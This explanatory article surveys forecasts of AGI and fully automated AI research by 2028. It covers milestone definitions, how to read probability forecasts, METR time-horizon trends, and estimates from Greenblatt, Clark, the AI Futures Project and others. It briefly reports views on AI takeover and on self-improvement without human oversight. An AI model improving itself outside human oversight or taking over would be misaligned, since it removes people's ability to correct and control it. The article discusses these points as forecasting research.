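# How likely is AGI within two to three years, and how much should that probability shape decisions now?

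## What is being forecast and how the odds are stated

People disagree widely about how likely AI systems are to do all of AI research by about the end of 2028, and about what that probability would mean for decisions made today. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI to overtake the world's best human AI researchers during 2027, while others think nobody has good enough evidence to make such a forecast. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly a result of wording, because people forecast different events under the same name and quote different numbers from forecasts that may be similar.

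Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people, but definitions vary, and the choice of definition can move the forecast date by decades. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every possible task, and 2116 for machines that could take over every human occupation. The answers also depended heavily on whether the survey asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or for the year that matched a given probability. Because definitions of AGI vary, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has largely stopped using the term and forecasts a series of narrower milestones.

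### The milestones in their expected order

The first milestone is the Automated Coder. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines it as the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's forecasting model also requires the AI coders to keep the project moving as fast as human coders without AI would, using no more than 5% of the company's computing power ("compute"). Without that limit, a system could pass the test by using a whole data centre for work that engineers do more cheaply.

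An Automated Coder may still need people to decide what is worth building. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research in roughly this way. Research engineers write and debug code, keep experiments running and build datasets. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas get computing power. The AI Futures Project calls the scientists' skill "research taste", and its next milestone after the Automated Coder, the Superhuman AI Researcher, requires it. A company has reached this milestone when it would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

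That is a slightly higher bar than full automation of AI research, when AI systems can do all the work of improving AI without human researchers. An AI that could replace only an ordinary research team would already meet the lower bar.

The next milestone expected is top-expert-dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. To meet the AI Futures Project's test, the system must be able to fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It need not do all of these jobs at once, but it must be able to do any tenth of them with half of the country's AI computing power. Where the group's charts use the term "AGI", it refers to this milestone, which is a higher bar than the ordinary definition's comparison with skilled people. Superintelligence, expected later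 still, is AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional.

Anthropic uses its own term, "powerful AI". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described this as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, interprets this in terms outsiders could check. On its reading, powerful AI could fully or almost fully automate AI research and the remote part of scientific research in most fields, and could take over the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. This is close to top-expert-dominating AI. In Redwood's timeline of how Anthropic's prediction might come true, AI research is fully automated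 one month before powerful AI arrives.

Only part of this order follows from the definitions. A Superhuman AI Researcher must also be an Automated Coder, but the definitions don't guarantee that it comes before an AI that beats top experts in law or medicine, or that the gap between the two is short. The AI Futures Project calls its own conversion from research ability to general ability very rough.

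### Why most of the debate concerns AI research

Most of the argument is about the milestones for AI research, because if AI does the work of improving AI, each improvement can speed up the next. The idea goes back to the early computer scientist I. J. Good, who wrote in 1964 that a machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion". Toner and colleagues, reporting on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, add two concerns that do not depend on an explosion. As AI took over more of the research, people would understand and oversee less of it, and they would have less time to react to the results. Much of this could also happen inside companies, out of public view, until the resulting systems were used elsewhere. Some observers regard AI research tools as a mundane step, comparable to the move from paper to spreadsheets.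 The workshop participants disagreed about how likely the extreme scenarios are, but broadly agreed that they are possible and justify preparation now.

The companies treat automated research as a milestone too. OpenAI has announced a goal of building a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to track how much AI research is done by AI. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes that uncertainty about alignment (whether AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend) makes it necessary to avoid self-improvement without human oversight.

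Forecasts of automated AI research are also easier to check. Redwood Research points out that employees of an AI company could tell fairly easily whether AI had taken over their research, whereas a claim about most white-collar jobs would take longer to settle and be messier. But a forecast of automated research is not a forecast of AGI, so readers need to know which event "50% by 2028" refers to before they interpret it.

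### Reading a forecast

Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster holds the following beliefs about when the Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive. The numbers are invented.

| Period of arrival | Probability for the period | Probability by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 12% | 47% |
| 2030 | 10% | 57% |
| 2031–2035 | 18% | 75% |
| 2036–2050 | 15% | 90% |
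| After 2050, or never | 10% | |

Her most likely single year for the milestone, the mode, is 2027, though she gives an 80% chance that the year will pass without it. Her median, the date by which she thinks arrival is as likely as not, falls in 2030. The mode is earlier than the median because much of her probability is spread over many later years, each less likely than 2027. Her probability of arrival by the end of 2028 is 35%. Newspapers could therefore report that she expects the milestone in 2027, that she expects it in 2030, or that she thinks it probably will not happen by the end of 2028, all without misreading her forecast.

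A median year does not determine the probability that AGI arrives by the end of 2028. Suppose a second forecaster gives a 3% chance that it arrives in 2027, 7% in 2028, 25% in 2029 and 30% in 2030. His median is also 2030, but he gives only a 10% chance of arrival by the end of 2028. For a decision that depends on the next two years, the two forecasters' probabilities differ by a factor of three and a half.

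After the AI Futures Project released its new model at the end of 2025, several newspapers mixed up the measures, comparing the project's old most likely year with its new median. In response, the project published *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which lists the two separately in a table.

Forecasts in words are harder to interpret. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House science office that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research notes that "we expect" sounds like a probability above 50%, while phrases in the company's other statements, such as "could" or "pretty well on track", sound more like a substantial chance, perhaps above 25%. Redwood settled on about 50% to have a specific forecast to test.

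Some forecasts come straight from a model, while others are a person's adjustment of the model's result. In December 2025, Eli Lifland's version of the AI Futures Model had a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. His own median was mid-2032, mainly because he allowed for undiscovered mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data.

Some forecasts also assume that AI development will not be slowed or disrupted. Lifland and colleagues give their November 2026 dates "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* likewise excluded government intervention, self-imposed slowdowns, large catastrophes and serious supply chain disruption. If the 35% in the table carries such a condition, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that would push the milestone past 2028, the probability that it arrives by then is 0.7 × 35%, or about 25%. Forecasters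 have not always stated these conditions clearly. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project acknowledged that its documentation had implied that its forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, while some of its authors were assuming none. It now forecasts what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible.

A government deciding whether to slow AI development needs to know how likely AGI is if nobody slows it, while someone planning a career needs a probability that accounts for possible slowdowns. If a high forecast persuades people to slow down, AGI could fail to arrive by the forecast date without proving the forecast wrong.

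### How AI progress is produced

Most quantitative forecasts of automated AI research rest on a simple picture of how AI improves. Researchers have ideas, turn them into code and test them. Testing takes experiment compute, the computing power a company sets aside for experiments. Labour and experiment compute produce better methods, such as more efficient training algorithms, better data and better ways of teaching a model to use what it has learned. The company then applies those methods in a large training run, which takes training compute and produces a more capable model. Once that model can do some of the researchers' work, it adds to the labour that produces the next round of methods.

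Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, puts the first half of this into a formula that others in the debate have taken up:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

"Software progress" means the rate at which methods improve, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponents add up to one, so doubling both research labour and experiment compute would double the rate of progress. Doubling labour alone multiplies progress by 2^0.55, or about 1.46. Four times the labour gives about 2.1 times the progress, and ten times gives about 3.5. Faster researchers still have to share the same machines, so each further increase in their speed adds less.

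Greenblatt acknowledges that the exponents are a judgement. He finds 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute somewhat plausible, and also the reverse, so ten times the labour could give anything from 2 to 5 times the progress. He trusts the formula only for increases of less than about thirtyfold. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* sets out a rival formula, which economists call CES (constant elasticity of substitution). Under this formula, if experiment compute stays fixed, extra labour helps less and less, and the pace of progress never passes a fixed ceiling. With the paper's example values, tenfold labour yields about 2.8 times the progress, not very different from Greenblatt's figure, but even unlimited labour yields no more than 32 times. The choice of formula therefore matters little for modest speed-ups but a great deal for an intelligence explosion.

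Under the formula, progress can speed up even if AI contributes no labour, because companies keep buying computers. Kwa (2026), in a note for the AI evaluation organisation METR, estimates that compute triples each year, which by the same formula raises the research input about 1.6 times annually. The formula describes the rate of progress at one moment and leaves out the tendency of good ideas to become harder to find. The original *AI 2027* timelines model mistakenly and implicitly assumed that AI which doubled the research effort would permanently double the growth rate of software efficiency. The AI Futures Project lengthened its forecast when it corrected this mistake.

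### Labour uplift and the pace of progress

Labour uplift is how many times faster AI makes researchers at their own work. Greenblatt defines an uplift of 4 to mean that a company would be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and having every employee work four times as fast without them, including in meetings and when thinking. Measuring the equivalent increase in staff can give a much larger number, because having four times as many employees helps much less than having the same employees work four times as fast. Estimating how much longer last week's tasks would have taken without AI also overstates the benefit, since people take on some tasks only because AI has made them quick. The share of code that AI writes has no clear relation to any of these measures.

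The pace of progress is how fast AI capabilities improve overall, relative to an earlier period. Researchers often measure it with a capabilities index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into a single scale so they can compare models from different years. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* is the main public one, and Anthropic keeps an internal version.

AI progress speeds up by less than labour uplift because limited compute for experiments restricts how much faster methods improve, as the formula shows, and better methods are only part of what makes models more capable. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better methods (software progress) and one-third to larger training runs, which faster researchers do not speed up. A labour uplift of 4 therefore multiplies the pace of software progress by 2.15, but the pace of overall progress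 by only about 1.75 (two-thirds of 2.15, plus one-third).

Confusing the two measures leads to large errors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns the pace of progress. Lifland and colleagues infer from it that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its earlier pace. With Greenblatt's numbers, that pace would require a labour uplift of about 3.7. Mistaking the 1.7 for a labour uplift would, by the same arithmetic, give an overall pace only about 1.2 times the earlier one.

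Estimates of how labour uplift converts into overall pace differ, which affects when a warning threshold would be triggered. Anthropic has used a doubling of the overall pace as its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Kwa, who counts only the research side, thinks a labour uplift of about 3.5 would be enough to double the pace. Greenblatt, who also counts training runs, puts the figure at a little over 5, and he reads the AI Futures Project's model as implying about 8. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its staff estimated their own uplift at around 4, and wrote that a doubling would take an uplift roughly ten times larger than it observed, or about 40. Greenblatt doubts that staff had really become four times as productive in his sense, and he thinks an uplift of 40 would do far more than double the pace.

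## The published estimates and how they moved from 2025 to December 2026

Published estimates of the chance that AI will take over all of AI research by the end of 2028 range from about a quarter to well over half. The AI Futures Project and several other forecasters moved sharply towards the high end in November 2026, after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Many of the lower estimates predate that assessment.

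### The estimates

In early 2026, Ryan Greenblatt almost doubled his estimate of the probability of full automation by the end of 2028, from about 15% to a little under 30%. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he attributes the change mainly to new models that beat his expectations, especially on very large programming tasks. His more exact figure is 26%. He defines full automation as the point at which dismissing every human researcher would slow the work by only about 5%. He gives 30% for an easier milestone, parity, which a company reaches when losing all its human researchers would hurt it less than going back to the AI of 2020. The concept of parity comes from the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, whose median date for it is about a year earlier than his. Greenblatt warns that his numbers are unstable, and he had moved towards later dates in the week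 before he recorded them.

In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a probability about twice Greenblatt's, according to *Anthropic's Jack Clark*, a machine-written news summary from gentic.news. In February, Thomas Kwa had described a simple model for METR in which AI research is 99% automated in about 2032.

Others forecast broader milestones. In July 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord gave the podcast host Rob Wiblin his forecast for "transformative AI", which he defines as AI that could take over the world if it tried and has already doubled the speed of scientific and technological progress. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, asked Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project about an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Nikola Jurkovic, who has worked on METR's measurements of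 AI capabilities, defines AGI as AI that can do 95% of the remote work that existed in 2022. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, uses the AI Futures Project's milestones.

Most surveys and crowd forecasts are older. Metaculus, a site that combines many people's forecasts, had a median of 2031 for its main AGI question in February 2026, down from 2032 or 2033 for most of 2025, according to the newsletter *AGI Timelines*. The survey of AI academics with a median of 2047 dates from 2023, so neither the 2031 nor the 2047 figure reflects METR's assessment. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of events and found that superforecasters, people with the best records on geopolitical questions, had expected slower progress than AI experts had. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, has newer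 forecasts on narrower questions, such as whether Google DeepMind will report that its AI has crossed a company threshold for automating or accelerating machine-learning research.

| Date of statement | Forecaster | Milestone | Probability or median | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Metaculus, in *AGI Timelines* | AGI, by the site's own criteria | Median 2031; 25% by 2027 | None stated |
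| February 2026 | Kwa, for METR | 99% automation of AI research | About 2032 | Result of a simple model |
| Spring 2026 | Greenblatt, Redwood Research | Full automation of AI research | 26% by end of 2028 | No aggressive policy response |
| Spring 2026 | Greenblatt, Redwood Research | Parity in AI research | 30% by end of 2028; median early 2031 | No aggressive policy response |
| May 2026 | Clark, in gentic.news | Full automation of AI research | About 30% by end of 2027; 60% or more by end of 2028 | None stated |
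| July 2026 | Ord, to Wiblin | Transformative AI | Median 2038 | None stated |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Automated Coder | Median November 2027; 10% by January 2027, 90% by April 2030 | As fast as technically feasible |
| August 2026 | Halstead, AI Futures Project | Automated Coder | Median January 2029; 10% by January 2027, 90% by January 2050 | As fast as technically feasible |
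| August 2026 | Lifland, AI Futures Project | Automated Coder | Median January 2030; 10% by June 2027, 90% by October 2070 | As fast as technically feasible |
| October 2026 | FutureSearch | Google DeepMind reports crossing a research threshold | About 31% by end of 2027 | None stated |
| 10 November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
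| 10 November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028, depending on the author | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| 17 November 2026 | Jurkovic | AGI (95% of 2022's remote work) | Median about end of 2027 | No deliberate slowdown |
| 18 November 2026 | Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | None stated |
| 27 November 2026 | Erdil, to Patel | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 | None stated |
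| 27 November 2026 | Kokotajlo, to Patel | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 | None stated |

### Which figures can be compared

Clark and Greenblatt made their forecasts within a few months of each other, for nearly the same event by the same date, so the gap between 60% and 26% is mostly a difference of opinion. Jurkovic's definition of AGI is close to that of top-expert-dominating AI, whose test also involves 95% of remote jobs. His median is about the end of 2027, so he gives a roughly 50% probability of AGI by then, which is in the middle of the AI Futures Project's range.

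Ord's 2038 and the AI Futures Project's 2027 are much harder to compare because they refer to different milestones. An AI that could replace every AI researcher would meet the project's research milestone as soon as it was ready, but it would meet Ord's only once science and technology were moving twice as fast. Ord thinks transformative AI within nine months is unlikely, but he can't rule it out.

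FutureSearch's 31% is a forecast about an announcement by Google DeepMind. The company could cross its threshold in 2027 and report it later, and other companies could automate their research without affecting the answer.

The gap between a forecaster's medians for two milestones can differ from the time they expect to pass between them. Greenblatt's medians for research parity and top-expert-dominating AI are about three and a half years apart, but he expects the step between them to take only about 1.75 years if parity arrives before 2035. Each step has some chance of taking a very long time, and adding the steps together pushes the median for the later milestone further out than their typical lengths would suggest. Greenblatt also thinks that reaching parity early would make a quick next step more likely.

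### The AI Futures Project's revisions

Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland had already changed their forecasts a great deal before they worked on *AI 2027*. According to the AI Futures Project's record of their past statements, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was roughly 2070 in 2018, 2030 by late 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021. He moved it to 2050 the next year, after AI did much better than he had expected on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. By December 2024 his median was 2032.

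*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) described in detail how superhuman AI could arrive in 2027, the year the team considered most likely. Their median forecasts were later. Lifland's was 2031, and Kokotajlo had just moved his from 2027 to 2028. His main reason was an argument by Lifland and Jurkovic, who estimated when AI would master the benchmarks for research engineering and then added time for the gaps between those benchmarks and real work.

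Lifland and Kokotajlo both moved their estimates later during 2025. Lifland moved his to 2033 in July, after the group corrected its model and evidence emerged of "downlift", where AI tools made some programmers slower. Kokotajlo moved his to the end of 2029 in August, after a conversation with Greenblatt. That month Greenblatt judged in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that progress in 2025 had been somewhat faster than before, but without very large jumps. By November Kokotajlo was saying "around 2030", because events were unfolding more slowly than in the scenario.

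In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new model that predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than its old one had. The main change was a smaller estimate of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. The group wrote that these improvements to the model had shifted its views more than new evidence had. In January 2026 Kokotajlo's median estimate for the arrival of top-expert-dominating AI was December 2030, and Lifland's was January 2035.

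The dates began to move earlier again on 2 April 2026. Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that his median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for top-expert-dominating AI also moved about a year and a half earlier. The main evidence was METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR had updated its measurements, and new models had kept to the fast trend. Kokotajlo now estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 4 months, and Lifland every 4.5, down from 5.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

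The August revision was smaller. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two methods of dating the Automated Coder, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. Both gave dates close to those from the time horizon, which somewhat raised their confidence. They also compared events with the *AI 2027* scenario. In April they had thought the Automated Coder would arrive in 2028 if events kept to about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August they put the pace at 70–90%, and a pace of 75% implied mid-2027.

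Kokotajlo's median moved to November 2027 and Lifland's to January 2030. Brendan Halstead, giving his own forecast for the first time, thought the model's estimates were overconfident and cut its 70% probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%. Some of the change since April may come from the group's new condition that development goes as fast as technically feasible.

On 10 November 2026 Lifland and colleagues returned to 2027, this time as the year in which they all thought the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive. They said the biggest single reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which they inferred a 1.7-fold speed-up. In August even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive of the three, had given that speed-up less than a 4% chance. They looked for the fault in the model but reached no firm conclusion.

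The forecast moved by more than the difference between the August and November headline dates, because the August dates were for the Automated Coder and the November dates are for the more demanding Superhuman AI Researcher. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. In late November, he told Patel that full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not in 2027.

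### How other forecasters moved

Jurkovic's forecasts followed a similar path, moving later and then earlier again. At the end of 2024, his median for AGI was 2027. Soon afterwards, he told a reader that he expected superintelligence in mid-2029, largely because he was allowing for treaties, pauses, sabotage and war. On 17 November 2026, he wrote that his median for AGI was back to about the end of 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown, and that METR's report was the main reason. The 2029 date was for a later milestone and allowed for disruptions, so the change from 2029 to 2027 does not measure how far his AGI forecast moved.

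Some forecasters had changed their estimates before the report. In March 2026 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that existing trends were consistent with transformative AI in one to four years. In July, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin brought his dates forward by about a year, citing AI companies' revenue and unexpectedly useful AI agents, among other things. He now found full automation of AI research "imaginable" in 2027 and plausible in 2028.

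The November report prompted more revisions, some without numbers. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, made a "strong update" towards shorter timelines because AI was better at AI research, and improving faster, than he had realised. According to Mowshowitz, Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz thought people should have made many of these changes months earlier, given what the companies were already saying, but he also worried that some people were now overreacting. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nobody slowed development and there was still nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2028.

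### The companies' dates

By April 2025, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, as Kokotajlo and colleagues noted. Redwood Research knew of only one AI company, Anthropic, with an official date. Anthropic forecast "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, and that period has not ended. Clark's estimate of a 30% chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2027 is a good deal more cautious, even though powerful AI would be expected to automate AI research too.

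OpenAI aimed to build an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met the first target, according to its own measurements. OpenAI used "intern" to mean AI that people can direct to do clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

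In October, FutureSearch gave a 43% chance that the announcement met a stricter version of the milestone, which requires the system to be "autonomous". It said the figure reflected deep ambiguity about whether the announcement met the requirements, and it had lowered its estimate slightly because "autonomous" was strictly defined.

OpenAI kept its March 2028 target date for an "even better" system (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*). OpenAI describes this system, an AI researcher, as able to work under human supervision, so the company could meet its target without fully automating AI research or building a Superhuman AI Researcher.

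Google DeepMind has one threshold for AI that automates machine-learning research and another for AI that greatly accelerates it. Its documentation for Gemini 4 Argon, a model it released in autumn 2026, lists both as not reached.

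## The case for a substantial probability

Forecasters who think AI may well take over AI research by the end of 2028 start from measured trends. For years AI has completed longer and longer programming tasks, and programming is a large part of AI research. These forecasters expect AI to take on the rest of the work too, such as choosing experiments and interpreting the results, either because those skills are also improving or because progress depends on them less than people think. They can also cite METR's November 2026 finding that progress at Anthropic had already sped up, probably mostly because of AI.

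### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known trend is in METR's time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the average time of the successful attempts (a geometric mean, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt). For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses experts' estimates. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results, which has this form:

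P(success) = 1 / (1 + (task length / horizon)^β)

The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the formula predicts the AI will succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts success 80% of the time, and is shorter.

GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that the AI has an even chance at every two-hour task. The horizon also does not measure how long an AI can work unattended, since AI usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person would.

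The tasks are also tidier than most real work, since they are self-contained and a program can score the answers. The professionals start without knowing the project, as a new employee would, so a task that takes them eight hours might take someone who already knew the project much less time. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged all of its work instead of running an automatic test. The trend therefore describes the part of AI research that suits AI best.

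### The trend so far

*Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) lists METR's approximate readings for leading models up to early 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the latest, from METR's November update.

| Year | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 6 hours |
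| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | About a working week |

METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months for models released since 2019, which multiplies it by 3.3 each year. The doubling time was about four months for models released in 2024 and 2025, and about three months for 2025 alone. The estimate in the November update is 3.6 months, which multiplies the horizon by about ten each year.

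*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that the fast pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, with the doubling time going back towards seven months. The argument was that companies had been quickly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes, and could not keep multiplying it so easily once it took up a sizable share of their computing power. METR's November figure shows no such slowdown yet, but it could still come in 2027.

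Progress also sped up on other measures, so the change is unlikely to come only from METR's choice of tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested four metrics and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, including Epoch's capabilities index and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The best fit was usually two straight lines, the second steeper, and the change apparently came from reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. That pattern looks more like the effect of one new training method than of AI steadily speeding up its own development. The trend supports the case for short timelines either way, but it does not by itself show that the feedback loop has started.

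### A measure short of hard tasks

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs both tasks the model can do and tasks it cannot, and it has been running out of the latter. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), released in January, enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Even the larger collection was nearly saturated by the next month, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The newsletter Understanding AI noted that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66 because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks. In May, METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

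Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's answer to this problem in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* on 20 November 2026. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that they added more open-ended work and tasks that they estimate would take people far longer than the old ones. These additions made it possible to measure a time horizon of a working week, but they also made the newest points on the chart depend more on estimates of how long people would need.

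Two reanalyses suggest that the trend is more reliable than any single time horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, though the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. It could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the doubling time as well as the horizons.

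*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rise between GPT-4 and o1 may therefore have required relatively little improvement in capability. The doublings of 2025 and 2026 were all above 30 minutes, so this finding does not explain them.

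Even people who know the measure well have underestimated its growth. In mid-January, when the longest horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra of METR made forecasts for 2026. In February she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her software forecasts already seemed much too conservative.

### Clark's argument that most of the work is engineering

Clark thinks AI research depends more on routine engineering than on brilliant ideas, which makes a long horizon on programming tasks matter more. Occasionally someone has an idea that changes the field, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. But researchers usually take a system that works, make it larger, see what breaks, fix it and enlarge the system again. Many other experiments repeat an earlier one with different settings. Clark calls this "meat and potatoes" work and argues that AI can already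 do a great deal of it.

His evidence is a set of benchmarks that resemble parts of an AI researcher's job. On CORE-Bench, where an AI must reproduce a published paper's results from its code, the best score on the hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. On MLE-Bench, a set of 75 past machine-learning competitions, the best score rose from 16.9% in October 2024 to 64.4% in February 2026. Anthropic also tests how much its models can speed up a small training program. Claude Opus 4 made the program 2.9 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

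AI was further behind on PostTrainBench, where AI systems train a small language model to do better on a given test. The benchmark compares their results with versions produced by the model's own human developers. In April 2026 the best AI systems scored 25–28%, against 51% for the human developers.

Clark concludes from this that AI can automate much of AI engineering, perhaps all of it. He is less sure about research. He wrote in May 2026 that AI could not yet invent radically new ideas, but he thinks AI that only did the engineering could still improve itself, though more slowly. If models keep getting better as companies enlarge them, they may also learn to supply the ideas. He puts the chance that an AI could plausibly build its own successor with no people involved by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. He expects this to happen first with a model behind the frontier, within a year or two,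 because frontier models cost much more and take many more people to build.

Part of the gap between Clark's and Greenblatt's estimates comes from their definitions. Clark would count an AI that built a successor slowly, but Greenblatt, whose definition allows almost no loss of speed, would not. Clark's benchmarks are good evidence for his claim about engineering, but much weaker evidence on whether engineering is enough, because each one comes with a goal and a way to score the result, and in real research someone has to decide what is worth measuring.

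### Why Greenblatt doubled his estimate and stopped below 30%

Greenblatt's article for Redwood Research distinguishes tasks differently, mainly by how easily and cheaply the AI can check its own work. If checking is cheap, the AI can write a set of tests, try something, see which tests fail and try again until its budget runs out. A bad decision does little harm because the next round of tests exposes it.

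He estimated that, as of March 2026, AI had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on software tasks that were easy to check and needed no new ideas. That was about 20 times longer than its horizon on METR's tasks, whereas he had expected it to be about 4 times longer. He tested AI on two such projects himself, each of which would take people between 3 and 30 years. After he spent an hour or two writing instructions, the AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on each, though the code quality was low.

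These results raised his opinion of AI's abilities and gave him a real example of faster-than-exponential progress, in which each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the one before. He had expected this eventually, because an AI that can always notice and repair its mistakes can finish tasks of any length, but it happened earlier than his median estimate. He also expected companies to use much more training compute in 2026 and thought better software around the models would improve their performance.

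He stayed below 30% because such tasks make up little of AI research. Many experiments need a lot of computing power before anyone knows whether an idea worked, and others need judgement to set up or interpret. When he gave the AI a hard AI research task that was easy to check, it made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress. It was poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue, and it spent most of its time on small adjustments.

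Greenblatt thinks this kind of judgement is improving much more slowly than AI's general ability to do tasks. One explanation he offers is that such judgement comes mainly from pretraining (the first stage of training, on very large amounts of text), where progress may be two to three times slower than in AI overall. At the rate he saw in the spring, AI was at least several years from matching top experts at getting results from expensive experiments.

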